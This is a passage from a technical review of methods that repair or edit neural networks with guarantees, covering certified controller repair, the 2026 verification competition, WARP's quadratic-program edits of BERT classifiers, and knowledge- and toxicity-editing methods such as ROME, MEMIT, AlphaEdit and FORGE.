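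When a new obstacle appears, the old certificate does not cover it. Lv and colleagues draw a box around the obstacle, keep the old certificate outside the box, and solve for new last-layer weights inside it. With the controller fixed, all three conditions are linear in those weights. The program imposes the conditions at grid points, with margins that depend on the grid spacing and the Lipschitz constants. It also caps the size of the new weights, which limits how steep the certificate can become. A final check covers trajectories that enter or leave the box.

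The program minimizes the total slack. If the slack is zero, the certificate holds throughout the box with no further rounds of counterexamples. If not, the controller itself may be steering into the obstacle, in which case no certificate can prove it safe. The method then adjusts the controller by gradient descent to reduce the slack, solving the linear program again after each step. If that takes too long, it retrains the controller and certificate inside the box.

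In four simulated control tasks, the linear program alone was never enough to restore safety after the first new obstacle, and restoring it took between 50 seconds and 16 minutes. By the third obstacle, the program alone was enough in every task, and the whole procedure, which started from the certificate computed for the previous obstacle, took 11 to 86 seconds. Retraining everything succeeded only for the first obstacle in three of the tasks, and otherwise did not finish within two hours.

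On two of the tasks, the repair failed with a box 0.6 times the default size, which left too little room. At 0.8 times and at the default size, the linear program succeeded within 15 seconds. At 1.2 times, the controller also had to change, which took 95 and 160 seconds, and at 1.4 times only local retraining worked. A finer grid permits smaller margins but adds constraints, and the number of grid points grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. The approach therefore suits controllers with a few inputs much better than image classifiers.

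### Controllers judged by what happens later

A rule that applies to a controller's outputs one at a time can take effect too late. A car may be at a safe distance from an obstacle but already moving too fast to stop. No action available at that moment satisfies the rule, and the mistake that needs correcting happened several steps earlier.

Kresse and colleagues search for that earlier mistake with ReachECO, a method for controllers that divide the possible states into finitely many cells and take one fixed action in each. At each time step, it computes boxes that contain every state the system could reach. When a box leads to an unsafe state, the method looks for a different action that keeps the system safe. If there is none, it moves back a step and looks for an action that keeps the system safe for one step longer. Corrections for different failures may require different actions in the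 same cell, so a solver for whole-number problems looks for a single assignment of actions to cells that satisfies all the corrections and stays close to the original. The method then recomputes the reachable states from the first step that the changes affect.

With finitely many cells, actions and time steps, Kresse and colleagues prove that this process ends, provided that the solver always finds an assignment if one exists. Any controller it returns is safe for the stated number of steps. If a suitable controller exists among the actions the search tries, and the boxes are tight enough to show that it is safe, the method finds one. These guarantees are stronger than any proved for loops that fine-tune a neural network. But the method adds a patch to a digital circuit, much as REASSURE adds small networks, and doesn't change any weights.

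On the cruise-control task, the method repaired and certified each of five controllers in about two seconds when it was given the states that made a collision unavoidable. It changed 8% of their actions, far fewer than the two fine-tuning loops did. Supplying those states in advance greatly reduces the search. On a smaller version of the task, the method took an average of 3 seconds when given the states, 29 seconds when it had to learn them along the way, and 163 seconds when it was neither given them nor learned them.

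In another test, a simulated car behaved safely in all 1,000 sample runs, but the analysis could not certify its controller as safe. ReachECO changed the action in 39 cells and certified the result in 42 seconds. The sample runs rarely visited some of those cells, so they may have missed a rare failure there. Alternatively, the original controller may have been safe and the boxes too loose to prove it. Kresse and colleagues can't tell which, and in the second case some of the changes were unnecessary.

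### What verifiers could check in 2026

Any method of editing, including ordinary fine-tuning, can gain a region guarantee if a verifier can check the finished network. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report how far the tools have come. Each task consists of a network, a region of inputs, a rule and a time limit. These are some of the benchmarks:

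| Benchmark | Parameters | Input dimensions | Tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence classification | 4,000 | 30 | 1,080 |
| Aircraft collision avoidance (ACAS Xu) | 13,000 | 5 | 186 |
| Vision Transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 | 200 |
| Image classification (TinyImageNet) | 3.6 million | 9,408 | 200 |
| Image classification (VGG16) | 138 million | 150,000 | 18 |

The winning tool, α,β-CROWN, solved 3,164 of the 3,373 tasks in the main track, proving the rule in 1,982 and finding a counterexample in 1,182. It computes linear bounds on a graphics processor and splits a problem into smaller cases when the bounds are too loose. A deliberately simple tool that searched for counterexamples and computed bounds, but never split, solved 1,551. Splitting tightens the bounds but takes more computing time. The time limit for each aircraft task was 116 seconds, but some of these tasks originally took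 days.

The total does not show how well the tools did on the largest networks, and difficulty depends as much on the region as on the parameter count. In one benchmark, an image classifier had to keep its answer while a camera moved by up to about a hundredth of a millimeter. Another benchmark used networks trained to be provably robust. Its designers ran α,β-CROWN on 60,000 tasks with 1,000 seconds for each, and 5% remained undecided. The share was 14% for one wide network.

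Verifiers also make mistakes. The winner gave one wrong or unsupported answer, and the fourth-placed tool gave 94. An edit-and-verify loop that accepts a faulty proof stops too early. A proof about exact arithmetic also may not hold for the program that runs, because the program rounds its results. Uddin and colleagues constructed a rule that their solver proved with no margin but that the running program broke by about 10⁻¹⁶. They therefore re-proved their main results for the smallest models with a margin of 10⁻⁹, well above the possible rounding error.

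Their own work applies verifiers to finished edits that disable part of a network. They ask for two proofs over a region, one that a skill is gone and one that another skill still works. The skills follow exact rules, such as detecting whether a text contains more opening than closing quotation marks. On a toy network with two separate skills, setting the weights of the unwanted skill's units to zero did not harm the other skill. The region in which the other skill provably worked extended 0.0996 beyond its original edges both before and after the edit. Adding a large constant to the hidden units' biases, a common way of steering a model, reduced that distance to 0.0656.

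Transformers were much harder. They represent each word fragment, or token, as a list of numbers called an embedding, and the proofs cover small changes to those numbers. An exact solver could handle a simplified Transformer with embeddings of eight numbers and texts of six tokens. With twelve numbers, it reached its 300-second time limit when the embeddings could vary. To cover every possible text in one query, Uddin and colleagues allowed blends of tokens as well as real ones. A proof for this larger set covers all real texts, but with eight tokens it was too loose for the solver to prove anything.

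Bound propagation handled a standard two-layer Transformer with 64-dimensional embeddings, allowing 448 numbers to vary at once, about nine times as many as the exact solver could. It proved that the unwanted skill stayed absent for changes of up to 0.0091, while a deliberate attack first revived the skill at 0.03. The true limit lies between these values, but the bounds are too loose to locate it more precisely. Replacing a single token moves the embedding by at least 2.94, more than 300 times the proved radius, so the proof for this model does not cover a text with one word changed.

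## A quadratic program inside a Transformer classifier, 2026

Changing one word or adding a typo can flip a text classifier's label. WARP, which Hsu and colleagues published in April 2026, takes a list of altered texts that a Transformer has mislabeled and solves a quadratic program for a weight edit that corrects them. It doesn't try to prove that no label-flipping change exists. The guarantee is again pointwise, but the edited weights lie one layer before the output.

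### Few unknowns in a two-label output layer

The output layers of WARP's test models, BERT and DistilBERT, receive 768 numbers for each text and have one row of 768 weights for each of two labels. The answer is the label with the higher score, so it depends only on the difference between the two rows. An optimizer therefore has 768 independent unknowns, although the layer has 1,536 weights.

Each listed text adds one inequality. An edit is guaranteed if all the inequalities are linearly independent, but at most 768 can be. WARP's largest test lists 908 texts, 108 to correct and 800 to preserve, so the guarantee does not cover it.

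The number of weights in the output layer does not by itself rule out editing only that layer. If the hidden vectors were in general position and their labels were random, a linear rule with 768 weights would almost certainly fit all 908 of them, and the chance would fall to one half only at 1,536 vectors. Real texts are harder to fit because an attacked text can have nearly the same hidden vector as ordinary texts with the opposite label. Separating them may then take very large weight changes, which would damage other answers. Hsu and colleagues argue that the output layer is too small, but their experiments did not include editing it.

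### Fine-tuning first, then a solver

Image classifiers often have many more labels. *Provable Repair of Vision Transformers* (Nawas, Tao and Thakur, 2024) edits the last layer of networks that sort images into 1,000 classes. These networks cut an image into patches, process the patches together, and pass one summary vector to the last layer. The paper's method, PRoViT, uses a linear program to minimize the L1 or L-infinity size of the edit.

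The last layer of one of the models tested has 769,000 weights and biases, too many unknowns for the program to solve quickly. PRoViT lets the program change only those that belong to labels in the repair set. The scores of the other labels then stay fixed, so the program only has to raise the correct label's score above them. For 700 images with 14 different labels, this leaves 10,766 unknowns and cuts the solving time from almost eight hours to 261 seconds. Accuracy on similar images rose by about 12 percentage points whether the program could change the whole layer or only this part.

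Nawas and colleagues also tried fine-tuning the last layer until every listed image was right, and a combination in which one round of fine-tuning comes first and the solver corrects whatever is still wrong. They tested all three on 10,000 weather-damaged images with 20 labels:

| Method | Accuracy lost on ordinary images | Accuracy gained on similar damaged images | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solver alone | 0.02 points | 31.7 points | 3,095 s |
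| Fine-tuning alone | 3.24 points | 36.2 points | 3,960 s |
| One round of fine-tuning, then solver | 0.74 points | 37.8 points | 3,576 s |

Fine-tuning moves the weights in a direction that helps similar images, and the solver then provides the guarantee without moving them much further. The program has no constraints to preserve the network's existing behavior, so it relies on the edit being small. This was enough for vision Transformers but not for ResNet152, an older kind of image network, which lost 11 points of accuracy with the solver alone and nearly all its accuracy with fine-tuning and the solver combined. Nawas and colleagues leave the reason to future work.

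The time savings also depend on the repair set having few labels. With 2,000 images spread over 400 labels, the combination took 31 hours on one model, while fine-tuning alone took 53 seconds. Ishimoto, Arcaini and colleagues (2026) found the same weakness in *REPTRAN*, where they applied PRoViT to the feed-forward network in a vision Transformer's last block. On tasks with 200 labels, the solver alone exceeded a 30-minute limit in five of nine cases. Fine-tuning alone was fast but overfitted the few dozen listed images. The combination broke 20% fewer correct answers on average than their own method, an evolutionary search over a few hundred weights, but took 51% longer.

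Hsu and colleagues write that the combination does not carry over to text, because the solver destroys the generalization gained from fine-tuning. They do not test PRoViT, so their results are not evidence for or against this claim.

### The program

WARP edits the layer just before the output layer. In both test models, the edited layer has 768 × 768 = 589,824 weights. Its biases and the whole output layer stay fixed.

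Let v be the vector that enters this layer, W its weights and b its biases. The layer computes the sums Wv + b and applies an activation function to each. A change D in the weights changes the sums by exactly Dv. The activation function then passes on each change, multiplied approximately by its slope at the present sum. If s is the list of those slopes, the logit gap between the right label y and its strongest rival c becomes

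gap after ≈ gap before + (w_y − w_c) · (s ∗ Dv),

where w_y and w_c are the two labels' rows in the output layer and ∗ multiplies entry by entry. The right side is linear in D, so it can go into a quadratic program.

WARP restricts the edit D, which has 589,824 entries, to the form D = UB. The two columns of U are the top two left singular vectors of the current matrix W, the directions in which W acts most strongly. B has two rows of 768 numbers, so the program has 1,536 decision variables besides the slacks. The resulting rank-2 edit can still change every weight in the layer. Because the columns of U have length one and are at right angles, the L2 size of B equals the L2 size of the edit.

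With the settings used in the tests, the program is

minimize ‖B‖² + 50 Σ ξᵢ

subject to these constraints:

- For each text in the repair set, the approximate new gap plus the slack ξᵢ must be at least 1.
- For each text in the preservation set, the approximate new gap must be at least 0.3, with no slack.
- No slack may be negative.

Only the preservation constraints can make the program infeasible. This happens if a preserved text's gap is already below 0.3 and no allowed edit can raise it to 0.3 while keeping the other preserved texts' gaps at or above 0.3.

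With more than two labels, the program constrains the right label's score only against that of the strongest wrong label, so another wrong label could score higher than the right one after the edit. All of WARP's tests had two labels, where this can't happen.

### Why one solution is not enough

The solver satisfies the constraints on the approximate gap, but the real gap can differ. DistilBERT's edited layer uses ReLUs, so the approximation is exact until an edit switches one on or off. In 2023, Tao and colleagues prevented such switches by adding an inequality for each ReLU on each listed input, which would mean almost 700,000 inequalities for 908 texts and 768 ReLUs. BERT's edited layer uses tanh, an S-shaped function, so the approximation is never exact there.

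WARP corrects the error by solving a series of programs. After each one, it updates the weights, measures the real gaps, and recomputes the slopes and the two directions for the next program. It stops when every text in the repair set has a real gap of at least 1, or after 300 passes.

For example, suppose the gap for a single tanh unit is 2·tanh(z), and the edit can change z directly. At z = −0.1, the gap is −0.199 and its slope is 1.980. To reach a gap of 1, the linear formula gives an increase in z of 1.199/1.980 = 0.606. But tanh flattens as z increases, so the actual gap is only 0.933. The slope there is 1.565, and a second step of 0.043 brings the gap to 0.9987. A third step brings it to 0.9999994. The error shrinks roughly with the square of the step, so a few steps are enough in practice.

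Each pass finds the smallest step from its starting weights, but the sum of the steps is not necessarily the smallest edit of the original weights. The two directions can also change between passes, so after five passes the total edit can have rank up to ten.

When Hsu and colleagues adapted the method to generated text in FORGE, they avoided this error by going back to the output layer.

### Fine-tuning before the edit

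If the slopes s are close to zero, even a large change to the weights hardly moves the gap. Hsu and colleagues measure this with a number κ, the length of the vector Uᵀ(s ∗ (w_y − w_c)) in the two-label case. For a single constraint, the smallest edit has length

shortfall / (κ × length of v),

so doubling κ halves the edit. Before any preparation, κ was about 5 for DistilBERT and between 0.5 and 0.6 for BERT.

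WARP raises κ by fine-tuning the edited layer and the output layer for up to 30 steps on eight extra examples. It then keeps the weights from the step with the highest κ. This more than doubled κ on BERT.

This preparation can alter 592,130 weights and biases, and the method doesn't limit how far they move. DistilBERT hardly needed it because its κ was already high, but the rule picks the maximum, so its weights changed too. On one task, the largest factor by which the layer can stretch a vector rose from 1.14 to 2.95. The quadratic program then computes a small change to these new weights, so the edited network may still be far from the original.

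The preservation constraints protect the labels that the network gives after fine-tuning, not its original labels. In one test, the original DistilBERT had correctly labeled 6 of the 108 texts in the repair set. The preparation caused the network to mislabel them, and the quadratic program corrected these errors.

Fine-tuning does not account for most of WARP's gains on unseen attacks. In three of the four tests, it changed accuracy on those attacks by no more than 1.5 points. In the fourth, it contributed 3.5 points of the total gain of 8.6.

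### The guarantee for corrected texts

If the loop stops before reaching its limit, every text in the repair set has a gap of at least 1. WARP checks this on the real network, so linearization error cannot invalidate the result. All 310 texts in the repair sets of the four tests passed this check after four to six rounds of solving.

The theorem does not guarantee that the loop will stop. In the tanh example, the curve lies below the tangent line, so with exact arithmetic each pass falls short of 1 and the loop never stops on its own. Setting the program's target to 1.001 while still testing for 1 would end the loop on the third pass. A more serious obstacle is a conflict between repair and preservation, which further passes may not resolve.

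Any method can gain the same guarantee by checking the listed texts before it stops. PRoViT's fine-tuning does this, and ordinary fine-tuning of all layers also corrected every listed text in WARP's four tests. The quadratic program differs by giving each preserved text its own constraint.

### The guarantee for preserved texts

The stopping test does not check the preservation set, so the guarantee for that set holds only as far as the linearization is accurate. On SST-2, which involves classifying texts as positive or negative, 798 of 800 preserved texts kept the full margin of 0.3 with DistilBERT and 786 of 800 with BERT. The smallest margin among the others still rounds to 0.300, and all of them kept their labels. On RTE, which involves judging whether one sentence follows from another, all 200 preserved texts kept the full margin with both models.

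The misses are probably this small because the last pass takes a small step, and the tangent is accurate over small steps. An engineer who needs the full margin of 0.3 could require slightly more and include the preserved texts in the stopping test.

### The certified radius

WARP also computes a radius within which the input to the edited layer can move without changing a corrected text's label. The radius is the gap divided by 2L, where L is the product of the largest stretch factors of the edited layer and the output layer. The proof treats L as a limit on how fast the gap can change, but a difference between two scores can change up to √2 times as fast. The radius is still valid because the formula divides by 2L, which is larger than √2 L.

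The median radius on SST-2 was 0.211 for DistilBERT and 0.016 for BERT, whose layer has a much larger stretch factor. These are distances between vectors of 768 numbers, and the method does not bound how far changing a word moves such a vector. For DistilBERT, the unseen attacks on SST-2 lay at a median of 37 times the radius from the nearest corrected text, and only five of the 1,207 were within 20 times the radius. In practice, the certificate covers few or none of the attacks it might seem to address.

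Hsu and colleagues then added random vectors of increasing length, 1,000 at a time, and recorded the length at which the label first changed. The median length was 25 times the certified radius for DistilBERT, and 250 and 400 times for BERT on the two tasks. They conclude that the corrected texts are far more robust than the certificate guarantees.

Random vectors are a weak test of that. In 768 dimensions, a random vector is nearly at right angles to the direction that lowers the gap fastest. Even the best of 1,000 would typically have only about 12% of its length in that direction. If the gap changed linearly, random vectors would need to be about 8.5 times as long as the shortest vector that flips the label. By this rough estimate, a deliberately chosen vector could flip DistilBERT's labels at around three times the certified radius, and BERT's at 30 to 50 times.

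The edit carried over less well to attacks farther from the corrected texts. The edited DistilBERT correctly labeled 88% of the SST-2 attacks that lay 20 to 25 times the radius from a corrected text, 69% of those at 35 to 40 times, and 47% of those beyond 50 times.

### Four tests

The attacks come from *Adversarial GLUE* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2021), a collection of altered texts from standard language tasks. Some attacks replace words with synonyms or typos, and others rearrange a sentence or add a distracting phrase. The researchers kept an automatically rewritten text only if it fooled three reference models, including a BERT, and at least four of five people still gave it the original label. These filters removed about 90% of the automatically rewritten texts. Because they favor texts that fool BERT, BERT scores worse on the collection than random guessing would.

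Hsu and colleagues used six of the attack methods. They compared WARP with fine-tuning all layers and with LoRA, which trains a low-rank change to the weights, here a rank-2 change to the layer WARP edits. They trained both alternatives on the repair and preservation sets together. In the table, "general" is accuracy on clean texts outside both sets, and "attacks" is accuracy on unseen texts altered by the same six methods.

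| Test | Repair set corrected: LoRA, full fine-tuning, WARP | General: original, LoRA, full fine-tuning, WARP | Attacks: original, LoRA, full fine-tuning, WARP |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2, DistilBERT | 75.9%, 100%, 100% | 98.2%, 97.5%, 93.6%, 91.4% | 22.3%, 56.7%, 50.2%, 69.0% |
| SST-2, BERT | 91.9%, 100%, 100% | 98.5%, 98.0%, 93.8%, 92.7% | 23.2%, 60.0%, 56.7%, 64.7% |
| RTE, DistilBERT | 62.7%, 100%, 100% | 99.2%, 97.0%, 80.8%, 83.8% | 37.4%, 32.3%, 36.3%, 44.1% |
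| RTE, BERT | 45.5%, 100%, 100% | 99.0%, 99.0%, 87.4%, 86.2% | 39.3%, 40.6%, 40.1%, 47.9% |

WARP had the best accuracy on unseen attacks in all four tests and kept the label of every preserved text. However, general accuracy fell by about 6 to 7 points on SST-2 and by 13 to 15 on RTE. The 800 preserved SST-2 texts came from the same collection as the 2,000 general texts, but DistilBERT still misclassified 8.6% of the general texts after the edit.

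The general sets contain only texts that the network labeled correctly after the preparatory fine-tuning. The edit can therefore only lower the score, and any clean text it corrects is not counted.

The attack scores also need careful interpretation. On RTE, both edited networks still scored below chance. SST-2 has two labels, so a network that starts at 22% could reach 78% by swapping them. WARP's general scores rule out a complete swap, but not a partial one. The attacked SST-2 texts are altered sentences from film reviews, while the preserved and general texts are Yelp reviews of businesses. An edit that reversed the labels of film-review sentences and left Yelp reviews alone would score well on every measure in the table. Accuracy on unaltered film-review sentences would show whether this happened, but Hsu and colleagues do not report it.

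The results for one attack method, which appends stock phrases such as "and true is true" to a sentence, fit this explanation. The edit raised DistilBERT's accuracy on these texts from 6.4% to 92.9%, almost exactly what swapping the labels would give. On each of the other five methods, the edited network scored between 60% and 71%.

### How many texts to list

Hsu and colleagues repeated the SST-2 tests with preservation sets of different sizes, always using the full repair set:

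| Preserved texts | DistilBERT: attacks, general | BERT: attacks, general |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 79.5%, 0.8% | 76.4%, 1.1% |
| 50 | 76.9%, 52.9% | 73.1%, 50.7% |
| 200 | 72.0%, 79.8% | 70.7%, 80.7% |
| 400 | 70.3%, 86.5% | 69.0%, 89.0% |
| 800 | 69.0%, 91.4% | 64.7%, 92.7% |
| 2,400 | 64.3%, 95.8% | 60.8%, 95.5% |

With no preserved texts, the edit nearly swaps the two labels. DistilBERT classified 20.9% of the attacks correctly before the quadratic program, so a perfect swap would have scored 79.1% on them and zero on the general set. The network mislabels every text in the repair set, so reversing its labels corrects them all. Nothing in the program discourages this unless a constraint protects the texts the network already labels correctly. The reversed DistilBERT also had the largest certified radius, with a median of 1.057, five times that of the version with 800 preserved texts.

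Even with 50 preserved texts, general accuracy recovers to only about half. Increasing the number of preserved texts from 800 to 2,400 cuts DistilBERT's general errors from 8.6% to 4.2% but lowers its score on the attacks by almost 5 points.

Enlarging the repair set, by contrast, raises accuracy on attacks and lowers general accuracy. With 10 attacked texts to correct and 800 to preserve, DistilBERT scored 33.2% on unseen attacks and kept 97.9% general accuracy. Correcting 50 texts gave 60.5% and 93.2%, and correcting all 108 gave 69.0% and 91.4%. On RTE, going from 10 texts to the full set of about 50 raised accuracy on attacks by 8 to 10 points and lowered general accuracy by 10 to 12. Hsu and colleagues conclude that enlarging both sets together improves both scores. But each of their experiments held one set fixed, and nearly every gain on one score came with a loss on the other.

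These experiments also allow a fairer comparison with fine-tuning, because they include versions of WARP that did less damage. With 50 texts in the repair set, WARP left BERT with 93.8% general accuracy, the same as fine-tuning all layers on 105 texts, and scored higher on attacks, 60.6% to 56.7%. On BERT, LoRA roughly matched WARP with 2,400 preserved texts on attacks, 60.0% to 60.8%, and had higher general accuracy, 98.0% to 95.5%, although it had trained on only 800 preserved texts. On DistilBERT, LoRA beat the version of WARP with 25 repair texts on both scores. However, LoRA left 8% of BERT's listed mistakes and 24% of DistilBERT's uncorrected.

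## Editing what a language model writes, 2022–2026

A language model writes its answer one token, or word fragment, at a time, and most prompts have many acceptable continuations, whereas a text classifier has one right label for each input. Before writing inequalities for a language model, an engineer has to choose a token and the alternatives it must outscore. Researchers started with a simpler case, in which the model has one fact wrong and the engineer knows the replacement.

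### A new fact as an equality

*Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) introduced ROME, or rank-one model editing, which writes a fact into a single weight matrix in the middle of a Transformer. Meng and colleagues tested it with false statements, such as "The Space Needle is in Paris", because a model that gives such an answer must have learned it from the edit.

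Each Transformer layer contains a small feed-forward network with two weight matrices. The second matrix, W, receives a vector k and outputs Wk. ROME treats k as a key that identifies the subject and Wk as the value stored under that key. An edit takes three steps:

1. Run the model on short random texts that end in "Space Needle", and average the vectors that reach W at the last token of the name. The average is the key k.
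2. Use gradient descent to find a value v that makes the model answer "Paris" when v replaces W's output at that token. A penalty discourages changes in how the model continues "Space Needle is a".
3. Find the change D to W that makes the output for k equal v and disturbs the outputs for other keys as little as possible.

The third step is a quadratic program. Let the columns of the matrix K be the keys already in use. In the form that Gupta, Sajnani and Anumanchipalli (2024), in *A Unified Framework for Model Editing*, give it, the program is

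minimize ½‖DK‖² subject to (W + D)k = v.

The objective is half the total squared change in the outputs for the stored keys. Write r = v − Wk for the change needed at the new key and C = KKᵀ for the table of products of the stored keys' entries. With a vector of multipliers Λ, the Lagrangian is

½‖DK‖² − Λ·(Dk − r).

Setting its derivative with respect to D to zero gives DC = Λkᵀ, or D = Λ(C⁻¹k)ᵀ. Putting this into Dk = r gives Λ = r/(kᵀC⁻¹k), so

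D = r(C⁻¹k)ᵀ / (kᵀC⁻¹k).

This is a column times a row, so the edit has rank 1. Nobody knows which keys a model learned in training, but the formula needs only C, which Meng and colleagues estimate from a sample of Wikipedia text.

If C were the identity matrix, the formula would give the smallest edit in L2 norm. Suppose instead that keys have two entries, that the first is much larger than the second in most stored keys, and that C has 100 and 1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. One output must rise by 1 for the key (1, 1). The smallest L2 edit is (0.5, 0.5), which changes the outputs for the stored keys by a total squared amount of 25.25. ROME's edit, about (0.01, 0.99), is 40% larger in L2 norm but reduces that total to 0.99, because it makes nearly all of the change in the second entry, where the stored keys are small.

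### Why inequalities need a solver

ROME needs no solver because its constraint is an equality. The zero-derivative condition and the constraint therefore form a system of linear equations, which ROME's formula solves.

With inequalities, one must first find which of them hold with equality at the solution. The last-layer example had two inequalities and therefore four cases, few enough to try by hand. With 300 inequalities there are 2³⁰⁰ cases, about 2 followed by 90 zeros. A QP solver finds the right set without trying every case, but no single formula can replace the solver.

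The edit still has a formula when it must satisfy several equalities. Gupta and colleagues derive one for a batch of facts in their method, EMMET, provided that the new keys are linearly independent. In practice, the matrix they have to invert is often so close to singular that rounding errors grow large. They add 0.1 to each entry on its diagonal, which stabilizes the calculation, but the edit then no longer satisfies the equalities exactly.

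To use the formula, ROME forces the layer to output one particular vector, although many others would also make the model answer "Paris".

### From equality to penalty to projection

ROME handles one fact at a time. *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (2022) introduced MEMIT, which inserts thousands at once by replacing the equality with a squared-error penalty:

minimize ‖DK‖² + Σ‖(W + D)kᵢ − vᵢ‖².

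Because no constraints remain, setting the derivative to zero again gives a formula, D = RK₁ᵀ(C + K₁K₁ᵀ)⁻¹, where K₁ holds the new keys and R holds the required changes in their outputs. C now includes a weight, typically 15,000, on the stored keys. As with the squared slack in the first section, the edit always falls short of its target, and in the two-entry example it raises the output by about 0.5 instead of 1. MEMIT also spreads the change over several layers, recomputing the keys after editing each one.

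After MEMIT inserted 10,000 false facts into the 6-billion-parameter model GPT-J, the model rated the new answer above the true one in 98.9% of cases. After 10,000 ROME edits in a row, the figure was 50.2%. Inserting the facts together seems to matter more than MEMIT's penalty, which probably doesn't explain the gap. Gupta and colleagues found that MEMIT's penalty and ROME's equality constraint gave nearly the same results on single facts in a single layer, and that EMMET, which also uses the equality constraint, performed much like MEMIT on batches of up to 10,000.

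*AlphaEdit* (Fang, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) makes preservation a strict requirement and still penalizes error on the new facts. It multiplies every change by a projection matrix P that removes the directions used by the stored keys. If P removed all of them, DK would be zero and the outputs for the stored keys would not change. Within the remaining directions, it minimizes the error on the new facts, the disturbance to facts from earlier edits, and the size of the change. This objective is also quadratic and has a formula for its minimum.

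The guarantee is approximate in practice. ROME's formula works only if C is invertible, and Gupta and colleagues report that it always is, because the sampled keys leave no direction entirely unused. AlphaEdit therefore treats eigenvalues of the stored keys' matrix below 0.01 as zero, which allows edits in directions that the stored keys use only slightly.

### Knowledge editing in 2025 and 2026

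Suresh and Hariharan (2026), in *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"*, repeated the original tests and confirmed the main results at 2,000 edits. On Llama 3 8B, 99% of the edits succeeded. But on prompts about related subjects, which the edits should not have affected, the model preferred the true answer only 69% of the time, down from 89%. Keeping the sampled keys' outputs nearly fixed evidently does not protect every neighboring fact.

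After 5,000 edits, success had fallen to 48–49% on all four models Suresh and Hariharan tested, which is about chance when the test compares two answers. GPT-J recovered to 98% at 10,000 edits, but they leave open whether this recovery is real. On Phi-3 and Gemma-2, success was already below 50% after 2,000 edits. Gemma-2 rescales the output of each feed-forward network, which may break the assumption that a change in W carries through linearly. The edited models also wrote incoherent text, and the researchers could not tell whether the edits or a fault in the published code caused it.

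Liu, Gu and colleagues (2025) found the same decline in *Energy-Regularized Sequential Model Editing on Hyperspheres*. Most methods collapsed well before 3,000 successive edits, with AlphaEdit lasting longest. Their own method also removes the part of each edit that lies along the weight matrix's main directions, and it scored 16% better than AlphaEdit on average.

The least-squares formula remains in use. *Capacity Allocation at the Source* (Chen, Deng and colleagues, November 2026) keeps MEMIT's formula and changes only how MEMIT chooses the target values. It adds an L1 penalty that confines each change to a few entries, so different facts interfere less.

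### From a toxic text to a list of inequalities

Some faults in generated text, such as insults, involve no wrong fact to replace. Some of these faults are still easy to specify. For instance, an edit can break a repetitive loop by requiring that the looping token no longer have the highest score. Toxicity is harder to specify because whether a word is acceptable depends on the words around it.

FORGE, which Hsu and colleagues published in October 2026, derives its inequalities from an automatic toxicity score between 0 and 1. The model first continues a prompt by greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable token. FORGE scores the text after each new token and stops once the score exceeds 0.1.

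The token at that point may not be the cause, since an earlier word can set up an insult that a later one completes. FORGE therefore removes each of the last five tokens in turn and scores the remaining text. If removing the latest token lowers the score by 0.20 and removing the one before it lowers it by 0.35, FORGE edits the model's choice at the earlier position.

Next, FORGE takes the 30 highest-scoring tokens at that position, tries each in the text, and scores each resulting text. A token is acceptable if its text scores at or below 0.1. FORGE picks the acceptable token that the model already scores highest. The inequalities require this token to outscore a few of the highest-scoring unacceptable tokens by at least 0.1.

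When several tokens are acceptable, choosing in advance which one must score highest keeps the inequalities linear but excludes edits that would have made a different acceptable token score highest. Sotoudeh and Thakur made the same kind of choice between two permitted aircraft advisories.

### The program on the output matrix

The output matrix is the model's last layer, with one row of weights for each token in the vocabulary. For a fixed vector h at the chosen position, the difference between two tokens' scores is therefore exactly linear in the weights. FORGE adapts WARP, a method for classifiers, but does not need WARP's approximation.

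For example, suppose the acceptable token scores 4.2 and two unacceptable ones score 5.0 and 4.6. If each row could change freely, the smallest L2 edit would raise the acceptable token to 4.67 and lower the other two to 4.57.

Like WARP, FORGE restricts each edit to the matrix's leading left singular vectors, here four, so the rows cannot change freely. The output matrix of Qwen2.5-3B has 151,936 rows of 2,048 weights, about 311 million in all, according to *Black-Box Inference of LLM Architectural Properties with Restrictive API Access* (2026). The solver has only 4 × 2,048 = 8,192 unknowns. It minimizes the squared L2 size of the edit.

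Besides the inequalities against unacceptable tokens, the program has three groups of preservation constraints:

- At positions already corrected in the same text, the accepted token must keep beating its nearest rival.
- At positions in the continuations of 50 neutral prompts, on topics such as weather and geography, the top token must stay on top.
- At positions corrected in earlier texts, the order of the tokens must also hold.

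All of them use a margin of 0.1. A typical program has several hundred constraints and no slack. Hsu and colleagues attribute its feasibility partly to the size of the output matrix, but restricting the edit to four directions removes most of the freedom that size provides. At any one position, a rank-4 edit can shift the vocabulary's scores in only four independent ways, so a longer list of unacceptable tokens could make the constraints conflict, although this did not happen in their tests.

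### Accepting or undoing an edit

Changing which token the model picks may make the rest of the sentence worse. After each solution, FORGE applies the edit provisionally, has the model write the whole continuation again, and scores it. If the score has risen by more than 0.02, FORGE undoes the edit, adds the offending token to the list to suppress, and tries again. Otherwise it keeps the edit and continues through the text.

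On GPT-2, the solver ran 17 times and FORGE kept 16 of the edits. These edits corrected all nine texts that needed correction, meaning that no opening stretch of the new continuations scored above 0.1.

FORGE's test does not require an edit to lower the score, and it allows a rise of up to 0.02 each time. With up to 15 edits per text, the score could in principle rise by 0.3 without FORGE undoing any of them. The test also covers only the text under repair, so only the preservation constraints protect earlier texts.

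### A ranking at one hidden state

Hsu and colleagues call the solved inequalities a certificate. It guarantees that, for one vector h, the chosen token outscores the listed unacceptable tokens by the margin. A similar certificate covers the preserved positions. Neither covers other prompts or later words in the same text.

Even at that position, the model may not write the chosen token. The edit changes the scores of all tokens, so one that the program did not list could score highest. And if the edit changes an earlier word, h at that position is different.

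The margin also offers much less protection when a model picks tokens at random in proportion to their probabilities, as chatbots commonly do. A token's probability is proportional to the exponential of its score, so a lead of 0.1 makes the acceptable token only about 11% more likely than the unacceptable one. A model choosing between those two would still write the unacceptable token 47% of the time. FORGE's tests used greedy decoding, which always picks the highest-scoring token, so any lead was enough.

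### One matrix with two uses

Many language models also use the output matrix as the table that turns input tokens into vectors. All five models in FORGE's tests do this. *Weight Tying Biases Token Embeddings Towards the Output Space* (2026) lists GPT-2 among such models, *Black-Box Inference of LLM Architectural Properties with Restrictive API Access* lists both Qwen2.5 models and Llama-3.2-3B, and Meta's *Llama 3.2 1B* model card reports the same for that model.

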